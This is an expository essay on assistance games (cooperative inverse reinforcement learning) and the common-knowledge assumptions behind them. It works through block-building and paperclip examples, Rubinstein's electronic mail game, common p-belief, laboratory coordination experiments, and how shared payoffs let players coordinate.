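# Assistance games when the human does not know the game the AI assumes

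## What an assistance game assumes both players know

An assistance game is a mathematical model of an AI system that tries to help a person without knowing what she wants. It has two players, a human and an assistant (many papers say "robot"). Each outcome is worth the same to both players, but only the human knows the goal that determines its value, so the assistant must infer the goal from her behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the model, which is also called CIRL after the paper's title.

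The name distinguishes the approach from inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique in which a program watches someone act and infers the reward she is pursuing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identified two problems with using that technique to give a machine its goals. A robot that copies the reward function of a person making coffee will try to get coffee for itself, when it should be helping her get some. The technique also assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching, but someone who knows a robot is learning from her has reason to slow down and demonstrate what she is doing.

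Making the human a player deals with the second flaw, but it requires an assumption about what she knows. In an earlier model, by Fern and colleagues in 2014, the human was part of the assistant's environment and didn't need beliefs about the assistant. A player who teaches the assistant has to predict what it will conclude from each thing she might do. The standard theory makes this possible by assuming that she knows the game, including how the assistant reasons.

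### Two blocks left to place

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses an example small enough to work through by hand. A human and a robot build a structure out of blocks, and only the human knows the target shape. At the point considered here, two blocks already stand in a column and each player has one left to place. The human goes first. A block can go beside the column or on top of it. The wide target needs both remaining blocks beside the column, and the tall target needs one beside and one on top. The team gains a point for each correct placement and loses a point for each wrong one.

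| Human's block, then assistant's | Points if the target is wide | Points if the target is tall |
|---|---|---|
| beside, beside | 2 | 0 |
| beside, on top | 0 | 2 |
| on top, beside | 0 | 2 |
| on top, on top | −2 | 0 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a game of this kind by listing its parts, ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩:

- S is the set of states, here the possible arrangements of blocks.
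- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and to the assistant.
- T gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions.
- Θ is the set of possible goals, here the two targets.
- R is the reward, which depends on the state, the actions and the goal, and which both players receive.
- P₀ is the prior, a probability distribution over starting states and goals.
- γ is the discount, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

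The game begins with a starting state and a goal drawn at random from P₀. Only the human sees the goal. From then on, both players see the state and each other's actions. A policy is a complete rule for acting. The human's policy determines each action from the goal and the history so far, and the assistant's does so from the history alone.

### Why the human needs to know the assistant's belief

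The assistant learns by Bayes' rule. The new probability of a goal is its old probability, multiplied by the chance that a human with that goal would have acted as she did, and divided by the sum of the same product over all goals. The rule therefore needs a model of the human. Suppose the assistant assumes that she places her block as if she were working alone, and tosses a coin when both placements would be correct. Someone who wants the wide shape then always builds beside the column, and someone who wants the tall one does so half the time. If the assistant began by giving the wide shape probability b, then after seeing a block beside the column it gives the wide shape

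b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b).

After a block on top, it is certain that the target is tall.

Now suppose the human wants the tall shape. If b is ¼, a block beside the column raises the probability of the wide shape only to 2/5, so the assistant still puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If b is ½, the same block raises the probability to 2/3, so the assistant adds a second block beside the column and the team earns nothing. Whether her placement is a good one therefore depends on the assistant's value of b. It also depends on the assistant's updating rule. Suppose b is ¼ but the assistant reads "beside" as a signal for wide and "on top" as a signal for tall, as it might if it thought she was choosing partly to inform it. A block beside the column then makes it certain of the wrong shape. How far an action moves the assistant's belief depends on the entire policy that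 the assistant attributes to the human, which Lazarski and Fernández Fisac count as a distinctive feature of assistance games.

A cautious builder could avoid both mistakes, since for the tall shape a block on top is never worse than one beside. A safe choice like this is not always available. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the two players make office supplies. The human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, and only she knows θ. She makes two items, either two of a kind or one of each. The assistant then makes ninety of one kind or fifty of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, the assistant initially considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, and it assumes that she simply makes what she values most. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1. But if she makes two staples, the assistant estimates θ at ¼ and makes ninety more, for a total value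 of 46.92. If she makes one of each, it makes fifty of each, for a total of 51. She should therefore make one of each, even though her own two items are then worth 0.02 less.

Changing only the prior reverses the advice. If the assistant is initially certain that θ lies between 0.45 and 0.55, seeing her make two staples lowers its estimate only to 0.475. At that estimate, the assistant still does better to make fifty of each than ninety staples, so she does best to make the two staples she prefers. A human who expects this assistant but gets the first one loses about four points out of 51, even though she and the assistant have the same interests and her reasoning is sound.

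The human already knows what she wants, so she needs the prior P₀ only to work out what the assistant believes. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac state that because both players know P₀, either can compute the assistant's current belief once they fix the human policy that belief is based on. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, concede that a real person cannot observe the belief. They assume that she can calculate it or infer it from what the robot does, and they treat her errors as random noise in her choices. This covers a human who is roughly right, but not one who is consistently wrong about the assistant's prior.

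### Equilibrium, and a planner who instructs both players

A policy is a best response to the other player's policy if no alternative earns more on average while the other's stays fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) defines a Nash equilibrium as a combination of strategies in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others'. A pair of policies is optimal if no other pair earns more. In a game with common payoffs, every optimal pair is an equilibrium, because a player who deviates alone produces another pair, which can't earn more than the optimal one.

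The reverse fails, as the block game shows. In one equilibrium, the human builds beside the column for the wide shape and on top for the tall one, while the assistant always builds beside. They earn two points whichever shape is the target. In another, she builds on top for the wide shape and beside for the tall one, and the assistant always places its block where she did not place hers. They still build the tall shape but never the wide one. Neither can raise the score alone, because the assistant is already responding correctly to her policy, and her choice makes no difference to the score given the assistant's policy. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral dissertation, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), proves in general that assistance games can have equilibria of unequal value.

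Finding an optimal pair of policies is usually very hard when two actors plan with different information, and the known solution methods take doubly exponential time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid most of this difficulty with a device from control theory. They introduce an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see, which excludes the goal. At each step the coordinator tells the assistant what to do and gives the human a table that assigns an action to every possible goal. The human looks up her true goal and takes the matching action. The coordinator sees the action, updates its probabilities for the goal, and issues the next instructions. This turns the game into a problem with a single decision-maker who is uncertain about one hidden fact. Such a problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), for which planning methods already exist.

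The hidden part of the new problem is no larger than the number of states times the number of goals, so some optimal pair of policies uses the history only through the current state and the assistant's belief. In the block game, the coordinator has four tables to choose from, and the best one maps "wide" to beside and "tall" to on top. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the same construction. Its weakness is that the number of tables grows quickly, and even a cooking game with two recipes and four actions for each player gives the coordinator 64 combined instructions at every step. Hadfield-Menell describes a shortcut that keeps only the human's best action for each goal, given a particular plan for the assistant. The shortcut requires the human to know even more, since she can pick that action only if she knows the plan,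 including how the assistant will respond to each action she might take next.

The coordinator is hypothetical, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in the 2016 paper. They describe the optimal pair of policies as the best the two actors can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns her goal. The reduction assumes that one can program both actors, which they call clearly infeasible. They leave for later work the question of how two separate actors would arrive at matching policies.

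### What common knowledge means, and how it gets into the model

Game theorists have an exact definition of what the coordinator otherwise supplies. Following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, let W be a set of possible worlds. A player's information divides W into cells, and she cannot tell apart the worlds within one cell. She knows an event E, which is a set of worlds, if every world in her present cell belongs to E. Write K(E) for the worlds in which both players know E. Then E is common knowledge in the worlds that belong to all of

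E, K(E), K(K(E)), K(K(K(E))), and so on without end.

A common prior is a single probability distribution p over W such that the probability each player gives to any event is the event's probability under p, conditional on her cell.

Assistance games usually assume both a common prior and common knowledge, and use P₀ for both, so the two are easy to confuse. Either can hold without the other. Two people may openly hold different probabilities, in which case their beliefs are common knowledge but they have no common prior. A human and an assistant may also share a prior over a large set of worlds in which the human is unsure what the assistant currently believes, so the assistant's current beliefs are not common knowledge. Common p-belief is a weaker version of common knowledge that replaces knowing at each level with assigning a probability of at least p.

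Under this definition, whatever holds in every world of a model is common knowledge in that model, since no cell can contain an exception. The simplest model of the block game has two worlds, one for each target, and only the human can tell them apart. The payoffs, the list of targets, the assistant's prior and its updating rule are the same in both worlds, so they are common knowledge even if the modeller never says so. This is why papers with nearly the same assumptions differ so much in which ones they mention.

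### The assumptions one by one

The assumption about the prior is the most explicit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that both actors know a distribution over possible reward functions. Taken literally, this is only the first level of the hierarchy. *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which adapts the model to an attacker and a defender with opposed interests, states outright that the prior is common knowledge.

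Both players must also know which actions exist, what they do and who moves when. The 2016 definition assumes this. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) states that both agents know the transition function. It also has the player who does not know the reward commit to a policy for a whole episode, which the partner sees before responding. The order of moves varies from paper to paper. The players move simultaneously in the 2016 definition, the human sees the assistant's move before acting in Fisac and colleagues, and the human moves first in the block game. A human who assumed the wrong order would be solving a different problem.

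The set of goals receives much less attention, although it is critical because, under Bayes' rule, a goal with prior probability zero keeps probability zero whatever the human does. To teach effectively, the human has to know which goals the assistant's prior allows and which features of the world the assistant uses to tell them apart. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues specify for a navigation experiment that the locations on which the reward depends are common knowledge, but their general definition addresses the matter only through its notation.

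The defining feature of an assistance game is that both players share a payoff. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016) states explicitly that the robot knows it is trying to maximise the human's reward, but not that the human knows this too. She must know it, because her incentive to teach the robot comes from expecting it to use what it learns on her behalf.

Fisac and colleagues point out that the human must reason about the assistant's belief, the assistant about her belief about its belief, and so on, and that the 2016 solution avoids this regress only if both players are rational and coordinate perfectly beforehand. They replace the rational human with one who chooses better actions more often, to a degree set by a parameter β, which the assistant must then know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a result of Aumann and Brandenburger that common knowledge of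 rationality is neither necessary nor sufficient for equilibrium. For two players, it is enough that each is rational and has a correct belief about what the other will do. The entry illustrates the importance of correct beliefs with a common-payoff game in which both players get 2 if they match on one option, 1 if they match on the other, and nothing if they fail to match. If Ann is sure that Bob will take the second option, and Bob is sure that Ann will take the first, each responds sensibly to that belief and they get nothing.

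The analysis therefore depends most on the assumption that both players know which equilibrium they are playing. Fisac and colleagues give the clearest example, in which a human presses a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Pressing blue can mean either blue or red, provided both players use the same convention, and neither the payoffs nor the prior favour one convention over the other. The 2016 paper sets the problem aside in a footnote. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer it for a restricted class of games by assuming that both players would find the behaviour of a human working alone salient and base their convention on it. This is plausible for blocks but doesn't help with the buttons, because a human working alone has no reason to press either one.

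*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much an agreed convention helps. Its players interact over T rounds with no prior over goals and no common language. The assistant sees the reward after each round, so it can learn what the human's actions have come to mean. The benchmark is a fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction unless a standard conjecture about computation is false. The guaranteed limit on the total shortfall from this benchmark grows roughly as T to the power ¾ without prior agreement, and roughly as the square root of T if the players agree in advance on a code that translates sequences of human actions into assistant policies. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms,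 that is 1,000 against 100. Even the version without prior agreement prescribes an algorithm for the human as well as for the assistant, so it replaces the assumption that both know a convention with an assumption about how the human learns.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) treats nearly everything about the game's setup as common knowledge. It recasts assistance as a signalling game, in which an informed player sends a message and an uninformed one acts on it. In the running example, the human works for an online retailer and must decide whether to refund a customer. Her utility function is drawn at random from a known distribution, and random noise is added to her judgements. Her message is a set of choices between options. The assistant updates by Bayes' rule and then carries out its own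 proposal, does nothing, or defers to her, in which case she may accept the proposal or switch the assistant off. The parameters of the utility distribution and the size of the noise are common knowledge. In the basic version, the human needs little of this knowledge, because her utility and noise fix both her message and her final choice, so she doesn't have to predict the assistant. The knowledge starts to matter for her once she can choose what to send.

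### Two kinds of ignorance

An assistance game models the assistant's uncertainty about the goal, θ, but not the human's uncertainty about the game. P₀ describes the assistant's initial uncertainty, and the assistant uses Bayes' rule to reduce it as the human acts. The human may be unsure whether the assistant started at ¼ or at ½, or whether it takes "beside" as a signal, but the definition has no symbol for her doubt and the solution gives her no way to resolve it.

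The model can be extended to let the human be uncertain about the assistant. John Harsanyi showed in the 1960s how to give each player a "type", a label that stands for all of that player's private information, including beliefs about the other player. The assistant's type could record its prior and its updating rule, and the human could hold probabilities over those types. But as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain, the 2016 reduction makes the game easier to solve because θ is the only private information. Giving the assistant private information too brings back part of the difficulty that the coordinator had removed. The larger model also still requires common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that any such structure implicitly assumes that it is transparent to the players. The human may be unsure which type of assistant she has, but she must still know the list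 of types, and the assistant must know that she knows it.

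## Almost common knowledge and the electronic mail game

Two players fall slightly short of common knowledge of a fact if, for example, both know it, both know that both know it, and so on through a hundred levels but no further. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein published a game in which even players this close to common knowledge act quite differently than they would with it. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, proposed a different measure of closeness, under which players who are close enough do behave much as they would with common knowledge.

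### Two generals and an unreliable messenger

Rubinstein's game is a version of the coordinated attack problem from computer science. *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) describes two generals camped on hilltops on either side of a valley, with the enemy below. The first general learns whether the enemy is prepared. If it is not, the two can win by attacking together at dawn, but a general who attacks alone will lose. The generals can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger.

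No exchange of messages can guarantee that they attack together. Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020) prove this in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* for a similar story about two hikers. Suppose some number of delivered messages were enough to make it safe to act, and take the smallest such number. The sender of the last message cannot tell whether it arrived. If the sender can safely act anyway, one message fewer was already enough, so the number was not the smallest.

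The generals can still coordinate most of the time if they don't require a guarantee. Suppose the enemy captures one messenger in a hundred. The first general could plan to attack whenever the enemy is unprepared, and the second to attack whenever a message arrives. If both keep to the plan, they attack together 99 percent of the time when the enemy is unprepared. Morris and Shin conclude that the paradox disappears for agents that simply follow instructions, such as the processors in a computer network. It returns when each general can see which messages arrived and then decide whether to risk a division.

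### The game and its payoffs

In the electronic mail game, two players each choose A or B, and the best choice depends on which of two states holds. Takamiya and Tanaka (2006) restate Rubinstein's payoffs in *Mutual knowledge of rationality in the electronic mail game*. Each player gains M if both choose the right action for the state, and a player who chooses B alone loses a larger amount, L. The tables below set M at 1 and L at 2, and list player 1's payoff first.

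State a, with probability 0.6:

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses A** | 1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| **Player 1 chooses B** | −2, 0 | 0, 0 |

State b, with probability 0.4:

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses A** | 0, 0 | 0, −2 |
| **Player 1 chooses B** | −2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A is the safe action, since it never costs anything. B pays only in state b, and only if both players choose it.

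Only player 1 observes the state. In state a, no messages are sent. In state b, player 1's computer automatically sends a message to player 2's, which automatically sends a confirmation. Player 1's computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a 0.01 probability of being lost. Each player then sees how many messages his or her own computer has sent and chooses an action.

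An average of 99 messages arrive before one fails, and each adds a level of knowledge. After the first, both players know that the state is b. After the second, both know that both know it.

### Why both players ignore every message

In state a, player 1 never gets a higher payoff from B than from A, so we can assume she chooses A. The rest of the argument proceeds by induction on the number of messages.

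If player 2 has received nothing, either the state is a, which has probability 0.6, or it is b and the first message was lost, which has probability 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004. He therefore believes the state is a with probability of about 0.993. Player 1 chooses A in that state, so player 2 would almost certainly lose 2 by choosing B, and he chooses A.

Now suppose player 1 has sent one message and received no confirmation. Either her message failed, with probability 0.01, or it arrived and his confirmation failed, with probability 0.99 × 0.01. The first is slightly more likely, because the second requires a success before the failure. She gives it a probability of 1/(2 − 0.01), or about 0.503. In that case player 2 has received nothing and chooses A. Even if he is certain to choose B in the other case, B earns her on average at most

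0.497 × 1 − 0.503 × 2 ≈ −0.51.

A earns her 0. She chooses A, although she knows that the state is b.

Player 2 faces the same calculation if he has received one message and no answer to his confirmation. He assigns a probability of 0.503 to the confirmation having failed, and he can infer that player 1 chooses A in that case. So he chooses A too, which gives player 1 a reason to choose A after receiving one confirmation. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so both players choose A whatever number their screens show.

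They earn 1 in state a and nothing in state b, for an average of 0.6. Always choosing B is also an equilibrium, but it earns only 0.4. A more reliable channel makes no difference. Even if only one message in a million is lost, a player who gets no confirmation still thinks their last message was slightly more likely than not to have been lost, so choosing B still earns about −0.5. With common knowledge of the state, the players have an equilibrium that earns 1 every time. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes this as a sharp discontinuity, because no finite number of levels of knowledge has the same effect as common knowledge.

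### Common p-belief

Monderer and Samet's measure accounts for how confident the players are at each level of knowledge, which counting levels leaves out. For example, a player who has not received a confirmation knows the state for certain, but thinks there is less than a 50% chance that the other player received the last message.

A player p-believes an event if, given her information, its probability is at least p. Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, defines common p-belief by putting p-belief in place of knowledge at every level. Write Bᵖ(E) for the worlds in which both players p-believe E. Then E is common p-belief in the worlds that belong to all of

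Bᵖ(E), Bᵖ(Bᵖ(E)), Bᵖ(Bᵖ(Bᵖ(E))), and so on without end.

Monderer and Samet also proved a way to establish common p-belief without checking infinitely many levels. Kajii and Morris (1997) state it briefly in *Common p-Belief*. An event is p-evident if everyone p-believes it whenever it occurs. E is common p-belief exactly when some p-evident event has occurred and everyone p-believes E whenever that event occurs.

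In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student in a class privately knows that the instructor will be late, and then one of them says so aloud, which makes it common knowledge. Suppose instead that the room is noisy, but each student who hears the remark is at least 95 percent sure that everyone heard it. Everyone hearing the remark is then a 0.95-evident event, and if it occurs, the instructor's lateness is common 0.95-belief.

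Common p-belief is more demanding than it sounds because each level of its definition is about both players together. Morris compares it with a chain that alternates between the players, in which player 1 p-believes that player 2 p-believes that player 1 p-believes the event, and so on. The two notions agree when p is 1 but can differ greatly when p is lower, because two events that are each 90 percent likely may be less than 90 percent likely to occur together. Morris constructs an event for which the alternating chain almost always holds at a p close to 1, although the event is never common p-belief for any p above one half. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) proposes another approximation to common knowledge, partly because its different definitions remain equivalent.

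### One message does better than ninety-nine

Morris and Shin use common p-belief to compare two ways for the generals to communicate. The "naive" protocol is the endless exchange of confirmations. In the "simple" protocol, the first general sends one message and the second does not reply. The comparison works equally well with the payoffs of the electronic mail game.

When confirmations can continue endlessly, state b is never common ½-belief, and so never common p-belief for any higher p. Both players give state b a probability of at least one half only if the first message arrived. For both to give that arrival a probability of at least one half, the confirmation must have arrived too, because without it player 1 gives only a 0.497 probability to her message having got through. The next level requires a third message and the one after that a fourth, so however many messages arrive, some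 level requires one more.

Now suppose that player 1's computer sends a single message and player 2's sends nothing back. If the message arrives, player 2 is certain of it, and player 1 gives it a probability of 0.99. Its arrival is a 0.99-evident event, so state b is common 0.99-belief. If player 2 chooses B whenever he gets the message, choosing B in state b earns player 1 an average of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.97, so she is willing to choose it. Over both states, this equilibrium earns player 1 an average of 0.988 and player 2 0.996, compared with 0.6 each under the endless confirmations. Yet the players reach only one level of knowledge, since player 1 never learns that her message arrived.

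The protocols differ in what player 1 can infer when no reply comes. Under the simple protocol no reply is possible, so she learns nothing from not getting one, but under the naive protocol she is waiting for a reply, and if none comes, her last message more likely than not failed. If she could commit in advance to ignoring the confirmations, she would get 0.988 again. Morris and Shin point out that the failure also depends on the players' different interests, since a player who chooses A when the other chooses B loses nothing.

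### When an equilibrium survives

An equilibrium is strict if each player would do worse by deviating alone. Morris and Shin state the main positive result for games with finitely many actions and credit it to Monderer and Samet. If a combination of strategies is a strict equilibrium when the payoffs are common knowledge, there is some p below 1 such that it is still a strict equilibrium when the payoffs are common p-belief.

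In the electronic mail game, the threshold comes from the payoffs. In state b, a player who thinks the other will choose B with probability q expects q − 2(1 − q) from choosing B, which is at least 0 if q is at least ⅔. Suppose both players choose B exactly when state b is common ⅔-belief. Whenever it is, each player assigns a probability of at least ⅔ to its being common ⅔-belief, and therefore to the other choosing B, so neither expects a loss from choosing B. A larger loss from choosing B alone would raise the threshold. If the loss were 99, the players would need common 0.99-belief.

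The block game's better equilibrium, which earns two points for either shape, is strict, because any change by one player alone lowers the average score. It therefore survives if the rules, payoffs and prior are common p-belief with p high enough. But this doesn't help the players find the equilibrium. In the game with the red and blue buttons, both conventions are strict equilibria, so both survive, and the players still don't know which one they are using.

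The restriction to finitely many actions is also essential. Morris and Shin imagine the two generals in peacetime, each choosing a spot on a long street. They would like to meet at the open-air bar at one end if the weather is dry, and at the restaurant at the other end if it is wet. One sees the weather, and the other has a forecast that is right 99 percent of the time, so the weather is common 0.99-belief. In Morris and Shin's payoffs, a general's own position matters only through his distance from the other, so each general aims for the average of the places where the other might be. Each general's dry-weather and wet-weather spots must then be 98 percent as far apart as the other's, which is possible only if both distances are zero. So in every equilibrium the generals go to the same spot whatever the weather, however accurate the forecast is, unless it is perfect.

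### Other ways to lose common knowledge

Morris and Shin call the endless confirmations an artificial and foolish way to communicate, but small measurement errors have the same effect. In an example from Kajii and Morris, two people each observe a number between 0 and 1, and the two numbers always lie within a small distance ε of each other. If the numbers are always identical, any event that rules out some range of numbers, such as both numbers lying outside a given interval, is common knowledge whenever it occurs. If ε is positive but small enough, such an event is never common p-belief for any p above one half. Someone whose number lies near the edge of the excluded range cannot be confident that the other person's number lies on the same side of that edge. Someone whose number is slightly further away cannot be confident that the other person is confident, and the same reasoning extends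 step by step to every number.

Uncertain delays can also prevent coordination. In another of Morris and Shin's examples, every message arrives, but either at once or after ε seconds, with equal probability. The generals have no synchronised clocks, and each suffers a heavy loss for every moment he attacks alone. The first general wants to wait ε seconds longer after sending the message than the second waits after receiving it, while the second wants to wait exactly as long as the first. No pair of waiting times satisfies both, so neither attacks.

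Farestam and Gurov (2025), in *Unattainability of Common Knowledge in Asymmetric Games with Imperfect Information*, give an example with a human and an AI assistant who exchange no messages. An alarm clock has one button that turns the alarm off and another that switches it between on and off. The clock doesn't show its state. The AI can see whether the alarm is on but not which button the human presses. In the morning the human doesn't know whether the alarm is on, and presses "off". Now both know that it is off. But if it was on before, the AI cannot tell which button the human pressed. Someone who pressed the switch wouldn't know the result, so the AI doesn't know whether the human knows the alarm is off. However many times the human presses "off", the two will never have common knowledge that the alarm is off. This result concerns strict common knowledge and leaves open how high a common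 p-belief they could reach.

### Would anyone really ignore seventeen messages?

Rubinstein did not believe people would play the game as the theory predicts. In a passage that Takamiya and Tanaka quote, he asks, "What would you do if the number on your screen is 17?" He found it hard to imagine anyone not choosing B if messages rarely failed and the loss L was only slightly larger than the gain M. He attributed the paradox to mathematical induction, which game theorists use in their proofs but people do not use when they reason.

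*Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (Strzalecki, 2014) turns this suggestion into a model. In Strzalecki's version of the game, a player who chooses B in state a loses 2 whatever the other player does. Each player has a level, which limits how many steps of reasoning they can carry out. Level-0 players don't reason and always choose B. Level-1 players respond to level 0, so they choose B unless they have reason to think that the state is a. Players at each higher level believe that the other player's level is somewhere below their own. Each extra level lets the induction run a little further, but at any given level it stops, so a player who has received enough messages chooses B.

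Whether some number of messages is enough for everyone depends on what the higher-level players believe. If each assumes that the other is exactly one level below, the number required grows with the level and has no upper limit. It stays bounded if high-level players think it likely enough that the other player is at a much lower level. Consider a level-2 player 1 who has sent one message and received no confirmation. With a loss rate of 0.01, she chooses B if she believes there is at least about a 34 percent chance that player 2 is at level 0. Strzalecki proves that coordination can survive even if some players have no limit on their reasoning, provided that they make up less than a third of the population and know it. The model still depends on what level-0 players do, since everyone else always chooses A if they do.

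Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, doubts that failing to think things through is the whole explanation. A general who has received several messages can work out which levels of knowledge are missing and still conclude that any sensible person would attack by now. Lederman argues that the mistake is to treat the game's background assumptions as common knowledge, in particular the assumption that both players are rational. Each step of the induction requires another level of certainty about rationality. Player 2 must be sure that player 1 is rational, player 1 must be sure that player 2 is sure of this, and so on.

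Lederman constructs an example in which one message in ten goes missing and the two states are equally likely. One possible type of player 1 irrationally chooses B after sending a single message and loses 11/19 on average. A rational player 2 who assigns probability 0.6 to facing this type gains 7/19 on average by choosing B after a single message. Because some rational players choose B after one message, others can choose B once their own computers have sent two, even if each of them is certain that the other is rational. The irrational player 1 need not exist, as long as someone further up the chain of beliefs takes the possibility seriously.

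Takamiya and Tanaka prove more generally that rational players can coordinate on B only if they have more levels of mutual knowledge of the payoffs than of each other's rationality. If they have five levels of knowledge of each other's rationality, they need at least six of the payoffs, and if their rationality is common knowledge, no number is enough. Players in this game therefore do worse if they know more about each other's rationality. The condition is not always sufficient. Lederman's and Strzalecki's explanations both make coordination on B possible but not certain, because they require the players to expect someone to choose B without a sound reason.

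### How people behave without common knowledge

In the laboratory, people do take the risk after a few messages, at least at first. Strzalecki describes an experiment, reported by Colin Camerer in 2003, in which people played a version of the electronic mail game several times. The experimenters capped the number of messages and paired the players at random each round, so that nobody could build an understanding with a particular partner. In the early rounds very few people chose the safe action, and nobody did after seeing six or more messages. As they repeated the game, people required more messages before taking the risk, until the number they required exceeded the cap. The early rounds fit Strzalecki's model, and the later ones look more like the standard prediction. However, the cap makes the game formally different from Rubinstein's, and Strzalecki notes that people have behaved differently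 in experiments with similar coordination games. Lederman cites three studies of closely related games, by Heinemann and colleagues, Kneeland, and Thomas and colleagues, in which many people also took the risk after only a few messages.

Bolander and colleagues ran a larger experiment on a game with the same structure but no messages. Two coworkers arrive at work ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10. Each knows only their own arrival time and must choose between the canteen and the office. They do best if both go to the canteen, but anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later has to go to the office. Someone who arrives at 8:50 knows they have time for coffee themselves, but the other may arrive at 9:00. Someone who arrives at 8:40 knows that both have time, but the other may arrive at 8:50 and not know this. Each ten minutes earlier adds a level of knowledge, but no arrival time is early enough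 to make it common knowledge that both have time.

The main experiment recruited 680 people online for up to ten rounds. Each started with a bonus of $10. Participants who were fully confident that their colleague would make the same choice lost only a cent or two if the pair met successfully or both went to the office. If the two made different choices, they lost up to $9.21 in a single round, and those who had been more confident lost more. Two people who always went to the office with full confidence would each have kept $9.80. The average participant kept $2.36, and only 46 of the 340 pairs finished all ten rounds with any money left. A separate group of 122 students played 30 rounds without real money and did only slightly better.

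Most people used a cut-off. They went to the canteen about 90 percent of the time when they arrived at 8:40 and about half the time when they arrived at 8:50. These rates barely changed over the rounds, even though almost half of the pairs in which someone arrived at 8:50 failed to coordinate. Moving the cut-off earlier doesn't solve the problem, because wherever the players agree to put it, one will sometimes arrive just before it and the other just after. When Bolander and colleagues asked which arrival time would be safe if the players could agree on one beforehand, about three quarters of participants chose a time between 8:30 and 8:50. Fewer than 4 percent gave the correct answer, that there is no such time.

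## Why shared payoffs help, and why they need a common prior

In the electronic mail game, a player who chooses B when the other chooses A bears the loss alone. This can't happen in an assistance game, because the players share every payoff. Rubinstein pointed out that if both players lose L whenever their actions differ, they can coordinate again, as long as the probability of losing a message is below M/(M + L).

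### The electronic mail game with a shared loss

Keep M at 1, L at 2 and the probabilities as before. Each outcome now has a single value, which both players receive.

| | State a (probability 0.6) | State b (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 1 | 0 |
| Both choose B | 0 | 1 |
| One chooses A, the other B | −2 | −2 |

The threshold M/(M + L) is 1/3, far above the error rate of 0.01. Suppose player 1 plans to choose B whenever the state is b, and player 2 plans to choose B whenever he has received at least one message. The plan is most likely to break down when player 1 has sent a message and received no confirmation. Choosing B then earns her about −0.51 on average, as in the original game. Choosing A earned 0 in the original game, but here it earns about −0.99 on average, because if her message did arrive, player 2 chooses B and they both lose 2. She therefore does better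 by sticking to the plan.

Nobody else has a reason to deviate either, so the plan is an equilibrium. It earns

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2) = 0.988,

compared with 0.6 if both always choose A.

Sharing the loss makes A risky too, which lowers the confidence a player needs before choosing B. In the original game, a player in state b had to be at least 2/3 confident that the other would choose B, but now 2/5 is enough. A player whose last message went unanswered is at most 0.497 confident, which is too low for the original game but high enough for this one.

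The chain of reasoning now runs the other way. Suppose both players plan to choose B only once their screens show 17. A player who is one step short thinks the other has reached 17 with probability 0.497, and so chooses B too. The player one step earlier then has the same reason to choose B, and so on back to player 1's first message. If the players don't randomise, the only equilibria are the plan worth 0.988, always choosing A, and always choosing B, which earns 0.4.

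Morris and Shin make the same change to the story of the two generals, so that a general who stays behind while the other attacks suffers the same loss as the attacker. Suppose the enemy is prepared with probability δ, and the loss is L times the gain from a successful attack. The generals then have an equilibrium in which they attack together with probability at least 1 − δ(L + 1). If L is 2 and δ is 0.01, that is 97 percent. The result holds for any method of communication, however bad. It relies on a theorem about common p-belief that requires a common prior and a p below one half. The shared loss guarantees that p is below one half, because the confidence a general needs is L/(2L + 1). However, the result is only informative if the enemy is rarely prepared. With a probability of 0.6, like that of state a, the formula gives a negative number, so the plan worth 0.988 needs a different justification.

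### Why the best joint plan is an equilibrium

A joint plan is a pair of policies, one for each player. With a common prior, both players assign the same expected value to each joint plan, so a plan with the highest value is an equilibrium. It remains an equilibrium after the players see their private information. If a player could then gain by departing from the plan, changing it only in that case would produce a plan with a higher expected value.

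Extra messages can't lower the value of the best plan, because the players can always ignore them. The plan worth 0.988 uses only the first message, so the players can follow it whether the computers send one message or exchange confirmations endlessly. With a shared payoff, player 1 is willing to ignore a missing confirmation without having to commit to doing so in advance.

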